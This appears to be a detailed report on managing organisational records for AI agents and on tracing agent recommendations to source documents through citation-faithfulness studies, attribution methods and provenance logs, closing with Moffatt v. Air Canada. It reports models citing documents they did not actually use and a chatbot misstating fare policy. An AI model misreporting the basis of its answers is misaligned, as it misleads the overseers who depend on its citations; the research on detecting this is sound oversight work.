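Retaining and withdrawing is the best choice for most superseded policies. Answering questions about the past then requires a second search method, such as the filter Prior and colleagues used to select the statute in force on the date of the facts. This option also suits the finance director's memo and the board paper that proposed a £175 limit, since neither should influence today's advice but both may matter in a dispute.

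If the law requires a company to delete someone's personal data, withdrawing the file from an agent's use is not enough. Deleting a file also does not automatically withdraw it, because a search index often holds its own copies of the passages. An agent may keep quoting a deleted policy until someone updates the index, and an overseer cannot check the quotation against the original.

### How LinkedIn retires content

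LinkedIn's customer support system withdraws content without deleting it. The knowledge base combines help articles, learning material and product documentation, all of which change often. At each refresh, software splits the documents into passages, converts them into vectors and loads them as a new snapshot. A pointer directs the search tool to the latest snapshot, so moving the pointer withdraws all the previous content at once. Each document also has labels for its product, language or region, and snapshot date.

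Suppose a help article lists the refund time as 14 days on Monday, and an editor changes it to 7 on Tuesday. After the refresh, the agent finds only the new figure. If a customer complains in June about an answer the agent gave that Monday, staff can in principle find the article the agent had at the time in Monday's snapshot.

Redirecting searches also helps when bad content gets into an index that would take hours to rebuild. LinkedIn could send the affected questions to a pool of content known to be safe. According to Wang and colleagues, this cut recovery from hours to minutes.

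However, a snapshot date shows when the knowledge base contained a document, not when the rule in it applied. In the hotel example, if the company had replaced the old policy in its knowledge base on the day it issued the new one, an agent using the latest snapshot could have promised £150 to an employee whose stay still fell under the old limit. An error in a source article also passes into every later snapshot until someone fixes it.

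Wang and colleagues tested the whole system against its predecessor for two weeks, assigning users at random to one or the other. The share of product and technical conversations that ended without a handover to staff rose from 33.7 to 42.7 percent. The trial does not show how much retiring old content contributed to this increase, because the new system also had automatically improved prompts, let the model decide when to search, and used automatic evaluations to guide further changes.

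Their measures would also miss many errors that come from records. A customer can leave with a wrong answer without asking to speak to a person. In an offline test on 100 support interactions, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from around 5 percent to less than 0.1 percent. But the test counted an answer as a hallucination only if it contained a claim that the retrieved articles did not support, so an answer that accurately repeated an outdated article would have passed.

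### Disposing of records that AI produces

An organization also has to appraise the prompts, answers and logs that its agents generate. Under *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo from the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) to federal agencies, whether these materials are federal records depends on how an agency uses them. A search that an employee tries and abandons is probably not a federal record. An AI-written meeting summary probably is one if it circulates among staff, and a log of an employee's AI use becomes one when the agency captures it for an investigation.

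Agencies may destroy AI-related records only under a schedule that NARA has approved. The right schedule depends on the type of document, not on whether AI wrote it, so an AI-written report follows the rules for reports. The government-wide schedules do not yet cover an agency's AI policies or data it keeps solely for training AI. An agency that wants to dispose of those has to propose its own schedule.

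An agency can destroy two categories of record very soon after creating them. It may destroy a "transitory" record, one that it needs for less than 180 days and does not need for legal or financial purposes, as soon as it has no further use for it. It may destroy an "intermediary" record, one that it used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists.

The rule on intermediary records makes sense for rough working material but is risky when an agent writes the later record. Suppose an agency treated the transcript of a phone call as intermediary and deleted it once an agent had written the call note. If the agent had confused two buildings, as in the Oak Court example, nobody could find the mistake by checking the note against the transcript. The rule permits immediate destruction but doesn't require it, so an agency can have someone check the note before deleting the transcript.

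The UK guide raises the possibility of keeping a daily AI summary of each person's Teams chats and routinely deleting many of the messages, an idea it describes as in its infancy. This carries a similar risk, because if a summary left out a promise like the one to Dovewood Analytics, there might be no written record of the promise left.

### Using AI to appraise records

Organizations already use software for some appraisal. Colavizza and colleagues describe experiments in which classifiers learned to reproduce experts' decisions about which e-mails had business value. Such a classifier can save a great deal of work, but because it is trained to agree with the experts, it will also learn any mistakes they make consistently.

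The UK Cabinet Office's records team spent several years building a tool to sort about 12 million documents in an old repository. The tool combines a list of revealing words and phrases with clues such as a document's format and location. In 2022 the team used it to review more than 5 million items and delete more than 1.5 million. *AI Insights* reports that the time saved was worth more than the cost.

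The guide advises teams to decide in advance how many errors they will accept. For example, it suggests that valuable items wrongly identified as ROT should stay below 1 percent, while 5 percent might be acceptable for worthless items that the tool misses. Even if only 1 percent of the Cabinet Office tool's 1.5 million deletions were mistakes, the department would have lost 15,000 valuable documents. The guide does not give the tool's actual error rate.

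Checking for such mistakes takes a larger sample than it may seem. For a very large collection, the guide suggests that people check 1,000 randomly chosen records. If the tool marks 30 percent of the collection for deletion, as the Cabinet Office's did, only about 300 of the 1,000 will be proposed deletions. If 1 percent of all proposed deletions are mistakes, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none is

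0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even a sample with no mistakes would barely rule out a 1 percent error rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Drawing all 1,000 records from the proposed deletions would reduce the chance of finding no mistakes at that error rate to about 1 in 23,000.

In 1956, Schellenberg denied that any technique could turn judging the value of records into "a mechanical operation". Language models can do far more of this work than any technique available then. For example, they can summarize a folder whose title gives no hint of its contents. But ability is only part of his objection. Whether an old travel policy is worth keeping depends on how far back the company wants to be able to defend its decisions, and a model can't learn that by reading the policy.

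The UK guide makes records staff responsible for deciding whether a tool is accurate enough to act on. They consult the department's record officer and the official responsible for the information before using it. The guide recommends logging the date of each deletion, the item's title and the reason. A reason such as "no ongoing value" would not help an investigator much, so the guide's advice to keep test results and track versions of the model is at least as important. Cook's appraisal reports similarly set out an archivist's reasoning for others to examine.

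### Evidence on whether a clean-up helps

A direct test would ask the same agent the same questions before and after an organization cleaned up its real files. No such test appears to have been published. *RAGStress* comes close, but it uses documents from benchmark questions and flaws written by a language model. It also compares clean documents with damaged ones, whereas a real clean-up would miss some flawed records and remove some good ones.

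A fair test of a records clean-up would have to include questions about the past. Suppose an agent answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a clean-up corrects 50 answers about current rules but makes 30 answers about earlier rules wrong. Accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent. A company that tested the agent only on current rules would count the 50 corrections and miss the 30 new errors.

For facts that change over time, a company may get most of the benefit of a clean-up by dating its records, without deleting any. In Murshed's tests, adding the year to each statement helped models almost as much as overwriting the old versions.

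## Tracing a recommendation to the document that caused it

Suppose a shop's support agent tells a customer that refunds without a receipt are limited to £300. The correct limit is £500, but a help article and a page in the staff handbook both give the wrong figure. An overseer who wants to prevent a repeat asks for the source of the answer, but "source" could mean four things.

| What the overseer may want to know | Answer in this case | How to find out |
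|---|---|---|
| Which documents did the search return? | The help article, the handbook page and six others | Read the search log |
| Which of them support the answer? | The help article and the handbook page | Compare each document with the answer |
| Which of them changed the answer? | Not apparent from the text | Change the documents and ask again, or examine the model |
| Where did that document get its figure? | The handbook's author copied the help article | Trace the document's own history |

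Support and influence are easy to confuse, because a model can cite a document that supports its answer without having used it.

### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the model received the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

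In their example, a model receives two documents and a question about the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" in every case below.

| How the model arrives at the answer | Document cited | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the answer in document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It knows the answer from training and finds a document that agrees | 1 | Yes | No |
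| It knows the answer from training and finds a document containing the word "Berlin" | 2 | No | No |

The first two cases produce identical text, so a reader can't tell them apart. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for settling on an answer and then finding a document to cite.

Models don't learn the shop's refund limit in training, but their citations for it can still be unfaithful. A model might take £300 from the help article but cite the handbook page, which also states that figure. An employee could still use the citation to verify the figure, but an overseer who corrected the handbook page might find that the agent's answer stayed the same.

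### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short statement from its answer that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The added words alone aren't evidence, so a model that cites the altered document for that statement is probably just matching words.

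The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was chosen at random. The rate was 57 percent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else. The abstract's conclusion that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness goes too far, because the figure measures how often the model cited documents containing planted words, which ordinary documents don't have.

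Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They planted four words in passages that the search had returned but the model had not cited, and added a control that measured how often the model would cite the same passages without those words. After subtracting the control, they found that the planted words led the model to cite the passage for 14.0 and 14.8 percent of statements on two sets of questions about Wikipedia, 9.1 percent on a third, and 2.9 percent on a set based on web text. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the words were planted, it instead cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

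The control made the most difference for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Counting citations anywhere in the answer, the model cited 79 to 90 percent of the altered passages, but it had cited all of them before the change, so the high rate doesn't show that the change had any effect. Wallat and colleagues' 55 percent comes from the same kind of passage, though they describe counting only citations for the chosen statement, which should avoid most of this problem.

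Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did 3.0 points worse on the web text. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

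Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The tests are therefore good evidence that wording can change which passage a model cites, but weaker evidence that the original citation was unfaithful.

### Citing a document for a remembered fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether an answer came from the documents. They picked a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value must have used the passages, while a model that repeats the original value has relied on its memory.

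In six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers that could be classified came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for the largest. In the four larger models tested, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory still carried a citation.

Small details of the test changed these rates. An early version left the passages' titles unaltered, which roughly doubled the apparent share of remembered answers because a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5 percent when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6 percent when it was more than a century off, though ignoring an absurd date may be sensible. In about a quarter of its records, this model also reported both values and flagged that the source looked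 wrong, which is what an organization would want.

Models probably answer from memory less often when the facts are private. Qwen2.5-7B drew 13.2 percent of its answers from memory when it could produce the value without any passages, and 2.9 percent when it could not.

### Four ways to look for the source

Planting words and changing values are ways to study models in general. An overseer investigating a particular answer can choose from four kinds of method.

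| Method | What it can show | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cites as it writes | Which document the model names | Almost nothing | The answer |
| A second model checks support | Whether a document supports a statement | One check for each statement and document | The text of the answer and documents |
| Software removes documents and recomputes the answer | Whether the answer depends on a document or group of documents | At least one extra run for each document | The prompt and, for precise results, the model's probabilities |
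| Researchers examine the model's internals | Which parts of the prompt or the model affected the output | From a few passes through the model to a long study | The model's weights |

Some systems prompt the model to cite as it writes by putting a marker after each statement, which the software turns into a link. Other systems write the answer first and then search for documents to attach to it. Wallat and colleagues call these later citations unfaithful by design, since the model did not use the attached document to write the answer.

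Software splits the answer into statements, pairs each one with a document, and uses a second model to judge whether the document supports the statement. This catches an answer that cites the night-life page for a statement about Germany's capital. It would also show the overseer that both the help article and the handbook page state the £300 limit, which helps in finding records to correct.

Checking whether a document supports an answer can't establish that the model used the document. In ordinary use, the document and the model's memory usually agree, so the text is the same whichever one the answer came from, and a checker given only the text can't distinguish the two cases. Abbas and colleagues found that several small checking models did no better than chance at picking out remembered answers, and they attribute this to the method rather than the checkers. Their experiment doesn't quite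 show this, because they had removed the remembered value from every passage. The cited passage therefore contradicted the answer, and a good checker should have detected the contradiction.

### Removing documents one at a time

Removal tests measure a document's influence by how much less likely the answer becomes without it. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) describes an efficient version, in which the software deletes one document from the prompt and has the model recalculate the probability of the original answer. This takes a single pass through the model for each document, because the model doesn't have to write a new answer.

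The method breaks down when two documents contain the same error. Suppose the model gives the £300 answer these probabilities:

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of answering £300 |
|---|---|
| Help article (A) and handbook page (B) | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.94 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing both A and B lowers the probability by 0.90, but removing either one alone lowers it by only 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. Testing the documents one at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant.

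Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging a document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. For A, there are two orders:

A added first: 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89

A added after B: 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01

Average: (0.89 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.45

B also gets 0.45, and the two values add up to the full 0.90.

A value of 0.45 is a share of the credit, not the effect of deleting the help article. If the overseer deleted it, the probability would fall by only 0.01. The value also doesn't show which document the model used. The model could have produced the same four probabilities by taking the figure from the help article and using the handbook page only when the article was missing.

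Each document's share also shrinks as more documents repeat the same claim. If ten documents repeated the wrong limit and any one of them was enough to produce the answer, each would get a share of about 0.09. An overseer who investigated only documents with large shares could miss all ten. The practical remedy is to group documents that state the same thing and remove them together.

When two records are wrong, an overseer testing whether an error came from the records has to correct both before asking the question again, because correcting only one may leave the agent with contradictory figures.

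Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require a probability for every subset of the documents. Eight documents have 256 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. ContextCite, a 2024 method, saves time by testing a few dozen random subsets and fitting a simple formula that estimates each document's effect.

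*MaxShapley* (2025) takes a different shortcut. It splits the answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from those scores. This may be a fair way to divide credit among sources, but the scores measure support, so the overseer can't use them to determine which document changed the answer.

### Removal tests on real documents

The problem with duplicates is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long reports that repeat facts, such as a figure that appears in both a chart and a sentence. They gave models six pages containing a fact and at least one copy of it. They first hid the place that a benchmark listed as the fact's source, and then every copy they had found. The table covers only questions that each model had answered correctly with nothing hidden.

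| Model | Still correct with the listed source hidden | Still correct with every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |

For 41 to 56 percent of these answers, hiding the listed source made no difference, but hiding all the copies made the answer wrong. An overseer who removed only the listed source would have wrongly concluded that the answer didn't depend on the fact in it. The percentages come from 25 to 32 answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose facts that had copies. Some answers stayed correct even with the copies hidden because the fact was still visible somewhere, such as in a figure.

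Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions involved a copied fact, compared with about a fifth in the main sample of documents. ContextCite also had trouble with copies because it divided the credit among them. On average, it ranked the listed source 13th when the fact had copies and between second and third when it did not.

Yuan and colleagues had a model find the copies automatically by describing the fact, searching for other places that stated it, and checking each one. The search found only 55 percent of the pages with copies, but hiding what it found had 78 percent of the effect of hiding every copy the researchers had marked. The overseer at the shop could use a similar search to look for every document that gives the £300 limit.

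A model's memory of a document from training can act as another copy, which remains when the document is removed from the prompt. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on a set of documents and compared the results of four removal-based methods before and after training. The rankings of the passages changed, although the passages had not. A low score could therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew what it said. Using the scores to judge whether each passage's content was also in the model's training gave results close to chance.

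If a company trains a model on its own files and those files include the £300 limit, deleting the help article and the handbook page may not stop the agent from repeating the limit.

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods for detecting whether a model answered from memory or from documents. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79. Removing one document at a time averaged 0.61. Even 0.79 was too low for practical use, because at most 45 percent of the answers flagged by the researchers' detector had come from memory.

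These comparisons need probabilities that the leading closed models don't expose. An organization using such a model can still remove documents and ask again, as Yuan and colleagues did with GPT-6.1 Sol. It should repeat each question a few times, because GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong answers on 3 percent of one group of questions even though its input was identical.

### Examining how a model decides to cite

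van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find out what makes it add a citation. They ran each question twice. In one run the prompt included a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other an unrelated one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching.

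After each copy, they measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence. When they copied from the relevant run into the unrelated one, the effect was

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

If the preference is 4 in the relevant run, −2 in the unrelated run and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the copied part restored half of the tendency to cite.

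Several parts of the model jointly controlled citation. Early layers matched a name in the question, such as "Uganda", to the same name in the document, and later layers combined the resulting signal with other signals. Disrupting one component in the middle of the model could remove more than 60 percent of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10 to 30 percent.

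The model's internal state when it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and rely on shallow cues such as matching names. In a further experiment that supports this conclusion, they amplified the relevant components by 20 percent, and the model added more than 90 percent of the citations it had previously missed, while its answers hardly changed.

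The study tested one small model, mostly on prompts containing a single document. Van Dort and Heuss did not map the components that produce the answer, so they can't show how much the two processes overlap. If other models work similarly, an agent could cite the handbook page mainly because the page and the customer's question both mention refunds.

Other researchers train classifiers, called probes, to recognize from a model's internal state whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its probes did worse when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer. Company files contain many such passages. For example, £300 may also be the price of a product or the limit for a gift card. Probes and activation patching both require access to the model's internals, so an organization that uses a closed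 model over the internet can't use either method.

### Recommendations that take many steps

When an agent works in several steps, the document that led to its advice may not be in the final prompt. Suppose one agent reads the help article and the handbook page and passes on the summary "Refund limit without receipt: £300". A second agent uses the summary to write to the customer. A removal test on the second agent's prompt will show that the summary mattered, but not how either document affected it. To find that out, the overseer has to repeat the test on the first agent's prompt, which is possible only if someone kept it.

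*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) automates this search. The software starts from a claim in the agent's answer and scores every earlier message by its apparent influence on that claim. It selects up to three of these messages and repeats the process for any that the agent wrote. If a selected message is a tool's result, the software goes back to the request that produced it and traces where the request's details came from. It stops at messages from the user or the system's instructions.

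In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single analysis of the whole conversation points to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. A step-by-step analysis finds an earlier message in which the agent worked out that the customer was eligible, then traces that to the customer's statement about being ill and the booking record that listed the insurance.

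Tang and colleagues call it "provenance collapse" when a single analysis gets no further back than the agent's own intermediate messages. In airline and retail conversations averaging 27 messages, their two best scoring methods found 18 percent of the original sources with a single analysis and 87 percent when applied step by step.

Finding the original source is easier than reconstructing the route to it. With the same two methods on these conversations, two of the models scored between 40 and 63 out of 100 for identifying the individual links, a measure that also penalizes wrong ones. Language models wrote the reference answers, and people reviewed only some of them. The conversations came from GPT-4.1, while smaller open models did the tracing, so the software works for closed agents as long as someone has kept the transcript. However, it only shows where information appears in the transcript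 and can't confirm what GPT-4.1 used.

An action can have different sources depending on which part of it the overseer is asking about. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The airline's policy explains why the agent could cancel, and the customer's message explains why it chose that reservation. An overseer investigating a wrongful cancellation therefore needs the policy, but needs the message if the agent cancelled someone else's flight.

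Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 such questions about recorded agents. On a test set of 1,041, their system of three small open models chose the right source 64.5 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole history, did so 60.4 percent of the time. Current models would probably do better, but either system would have pointed an overseer to the wrong source more than a third of the time. The small models use much less compute than removal tests, since each needs two forward passes and one backward pass per question, while removal tests need about 41 to 64 forward passes. Like *Tokengeist*, the system traces the visible history, not the agent's internal reasoning.

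*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) shows a model an agent's history one step at a time and measures how much each step raises the probability of the final action. It then searches the most influential steps for the sentences responsible. Duplicates are a problem for this method too. In the refund example, whichever document the agent read first would score 0.89 and the other would score 0.01.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes changing one step and rerunning the agent from there to see whether the outcome changes. It cites a benchmark on which the best methods named the step responsible for a failure only about 14 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues have since reached 24 percent on the benchmark's automatically generated cases and 16 percent on its hand-written ones. Rerunning an agent takes more work than analysing a transcript. The agent may choose different searches by chance,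 so the overseer needs several runs. These must use a copy of the company's systems so that the agent doesn't issue another refund.

But rerunning the agent without a document can reveal an influence that deleting the document from a finished transcript would miss. In the hotel example, the outdated travel policy could lead the agent to other documents from 2022. If the final answer relied on those, deleting the outdated policy from the transcript would barely change the answer's probability. In a new run with that policy removed before the first search, the agent might find the 2026 policy instead.

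Removing documents can't reveal the effect of a document the agent never found. Suppose the shop has a current policy with the £500 limit, but the search missed it. Even a perfect trace would lead to the help article and the handbook page, but not to the policy. The overseer would have to find the policy independently, add it to the prompt and ask the question again.

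## What provenance tracking gives an overseer

An overseer can trace a recommendation through several agents only if there is a record of what each agent searched for, read and wrote. Software can keep this record, called a provenance log, automatically.

### What a provenance log contains

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes a general model for provenance called PROV. It has three basic categories. An entity is a piece of data, such as a file or an answer. An activity, such as a search, uses some entities and produces others. An agent is a person, organization or program responsible for an activity, so a finance clerk and an AI system can both be agents in PROV.

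*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the provenance model to AI agents. It adds categories for tool calls, prompts, responses and language model calls, and links each language model call to the model's name, provider and settings. The paper demonstrates this on a planned system for a metal 3D printer, in which an AI agent makes a decision for each layer and every decision affects the next.

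The same categories apply to the hotel example. An employee stays in Leeds on 20 February 2026, when the limit is £150, and claims that amount. A finance clerk asks an agent how much to pay. The agent's search finds the 2022 policy but misses the 2026 one.

| Activity | What it used | What it produced | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, 10 March 2022 | The signed travel policy | Policy file, version 1 | Personnel office |
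| Indexing, 5 January 2026 | Policy file, version 1 | Six passages | Indexing program |
| Search, 4 March 2026 | The query "hotel limit Leeds" and the index | Passage 3 | Expenses agent |
| Model call, 4 March 2026 | The clerk's question, passage 3 and a named version of the model | "Pay £110" | Expenses agent |
| Approval, 5 March 2026 | The recommendation | A payment of £110 | Finance clerk |

An overseer can follow the chain up from the payment to the policy file, or down from the file to every recommendation it may have affected. A company would have to add some of these entries itself. For example, Souza and colleagues' first version records only an agent's ID and name, although their model can include version histories.

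Archivists would add paradata, which is documentation of how people used a tool to make or process a record. Survey researchers coined the word for data about how an interview went, such as how long each answer took. For the expenses agent, paradata would include its instructions, the tests the company ran before adopting it, and the clerk's training. The log shows that the clerk approved the payment, and paradata could show whether anyone had asked the clerk to compare the figure with the policy. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related argument that logs of system events are not enough because many serious failures come from how people delegate to an AI system and oversee it.

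### The argument that tracking secures oversight

The case for relying on provenance tracking has five premises:

1. The log is complete.
2. It identifies the record that influenced the recommendation.
3. The overseer looks at that record.
4. The overseer can recognize the flaw in it.
5. The correction reaches every recommendation the record affected.

If all five hold, a flawed record can do only limited harm. How much each one matters depends on the overseer's goal.

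| Task | What the overseer needs | What a log provides |
|---|---|---|
| Check a recommendation before acting on it | A quick way to see whether its source still applies | A link to the source |
| Investigate a recommendation afterwards | Everything the agent searched for, read and wrote, in the versions it had then | Nearly all of this |
| Find every decision that a bad record touched | A search that starts from the record | A list of candidates |

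Investigators nearly always look at the source of a recommendation, because a complaint or an accident has given them a reason to. In the Amazon incident, they could have used a log of what the AI tool read to tell whether it repeated the wiki or drew its own conclusion. Someone checking recommendations in advance has no such reason to look at the source, and most of the recommendations will be fine.

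### What the log leaves out

An overseer can use a log to trace an error only while the log is retained. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that was introducing an AI search tool for personnel questions. They obtained about a year of search logs from the old system but only two weeks from the new one, because of the vendor's retention policy. If the company's own investigators faced the same limit, and an employee learned in September that an answer from July was wrong, the log of that answer would no longer be available.

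The citations in an answer cannot replace a log. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot of an assistant at Bloomberg, in which 55 staff made about 4,000 queries. The assistant sometimes invented links, cited documents that did not contain the text in question, or cited documents so long that users struggled to find the passage. When Kabra and colleagues reran about 500 of the queries with ordinary prompts, 18 percent of the answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cited at least one document that the search had not returned.

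Their remedy is to have the model copy out relevant passages before it writes anything. Software then compares each passage with the document it supposedly came from:

overlap = (five-word sequences found in both) / (five-word sequences in the passage)

If the overlap is above 0.7, the software keeps the passage. If it is lower but above zero, the software keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, the software searches the other retrieved documents for the passage, then corrects the link if it finds a match and discards the passage if it doesn't. The model writes its answer from what remains, and each citation opens the document at the highlighted text. This eliminated citations to documents outside the search results. With the same model, the share of answers citing a document that experts considered sufficient rose from 73 to 93 percent, and each query took about two seconds longer.

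Even a complete log does not show which inputs influenced an answer. In PROV, "used" means only that an activity took something as input, so if a prompt contains eight passages, the log links all eight to the answer in the same way. The model's citations can also point to passages that did not affect the answer. To find the passage that did, an overseer still has to rerun the prompt with passages removed and check whether the answer changes. The log makes this test possible by preserving the prompt.

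### Do people open the sources?

Experiments with chatbots suggest that people seldom check the sources an answer cites. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got random links taken from other people's questions. Hovering the mouse over a citation revealed its web address. Participants hovered for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10 percent, and 58 percent of those who saw citations never did. The share who read a source was probably smaller, since hovering shows only an address.

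Citations increased people's trust even when the links were random, though relevant links increased it more. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, but they were more likely to check when there were five. Participants also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The experiment can't establish whether doubt led them to check or checking led them to doubt. If doubt came first, people will tend to miss errors that look plausible, such as a hotel limit of £110.

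Asking people to judge accuracy does not seem to solve the problem. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Engagement with references was highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references. This was a small preliminary study of chatbots from 2025, and mouse movements are an imperfect measure of attention.

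*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, most of whom said they verified answers at least some of the time. That is compatible with the low rates of checking in the experiments, because someone who checks one answer in ten does check some of the time. The paper also reports an experiment with 5,151 people, in which showing sources or the chatbot's confidence slightly changed first impressions of an answer. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

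There is much less evidence from workplaces. Of the 25 employees who answered Ali and colleagues' survey, 13 said they never or rarely clicked the sources in AI answers, and 12 said they did so sometimes or often. Some didn't click because the answer already gave them what they needed. One interviewee thought colleagues "innately trust things internally", which suggests that employees may check an approved company tool less than a public chatbot. The sample is too small to represent even that company. None of these studies measured how often people open the sources when their job is to approve an agent's recommendations, so the figures for chatbot users are only a rough guide to what overseers do.

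Overseers have more reason to check sources than chatbot users do, but they may not have the time. If an agent makes 500 recommendations a day and checking the source for each takes three minutes, checking them all takes 25 hours, which is more than three people can do in a normal working day. A company will usually have to choose which recommendations to check, such as those that involve large sums or are hard to reverse.

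Better interface design can get people to check sources more often. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested an interface that unfolds a citation in stages, and participants opened the source papers more often than with an ordinary document chatbot. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people engaged more with evidence in a drop-down panel next to the answer than with links to other sites. With this kind of design, the expenses agent would show the clerk the sentence from the policy, with its date, beside the recommendation.

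### Recognizing a flawed source

Suppose the clerk does open the 2022 policy. It is authentic and signed, and it gives a limit of £110, just as the agent reported. Every entry in the log is correct, and the log shows where the advice came from, but it doesn't show that the policy has been superseded and the advice is wrong. To find that out, the clerk would have to know about the 2026 policy, which the search missed, or look through the rest of the folder as an archivist would.

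Kabra and colleagues overstate their check's effect when they write that it prevents the spread of misinformation in fields such as law and finance. The outdated sentence "Staff may claim up to £110 a night for hotels" would pass with a perfect overlap of 1.

PROV has a similar limit. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on ag
provenance, points out that PROV has no direct way to express that one piece of evidence supports or contradicts another. A person or another model must compare the documents' contents to establish such a link, whereas PROV was designed to record how the documents were produced.

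Some types of flaw are easier for an overseer to spot than others. A doctor may notice the slant in a note that a patient "is insisting" on his pain, but the housing association's complaint log looks normal even though it lacks most complaints made by phone.

People can also miss flaws that take no background knowledge to spot. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment in which participants who saw references spent longer on their first answer and clicked more, but it found no evidence that they noticed when the links were invalid. At the company Ali and colleagues studied, employees who noticed poor answers sometimes blamed the AI when the cause was outdated or badly organized articles.

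The most useful addition to a citation is therefore the record's status, such as "applies to stays before 1 February 2026". Seeing this, the clerk could reject the recommendation in seconds, provided someone keeps the status up to date.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page on the same site, according to which the airline did not accept such requests after the trip.

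Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for about $1,640 in total and applied for the discount within days. Air Canada eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

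Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the site. The airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

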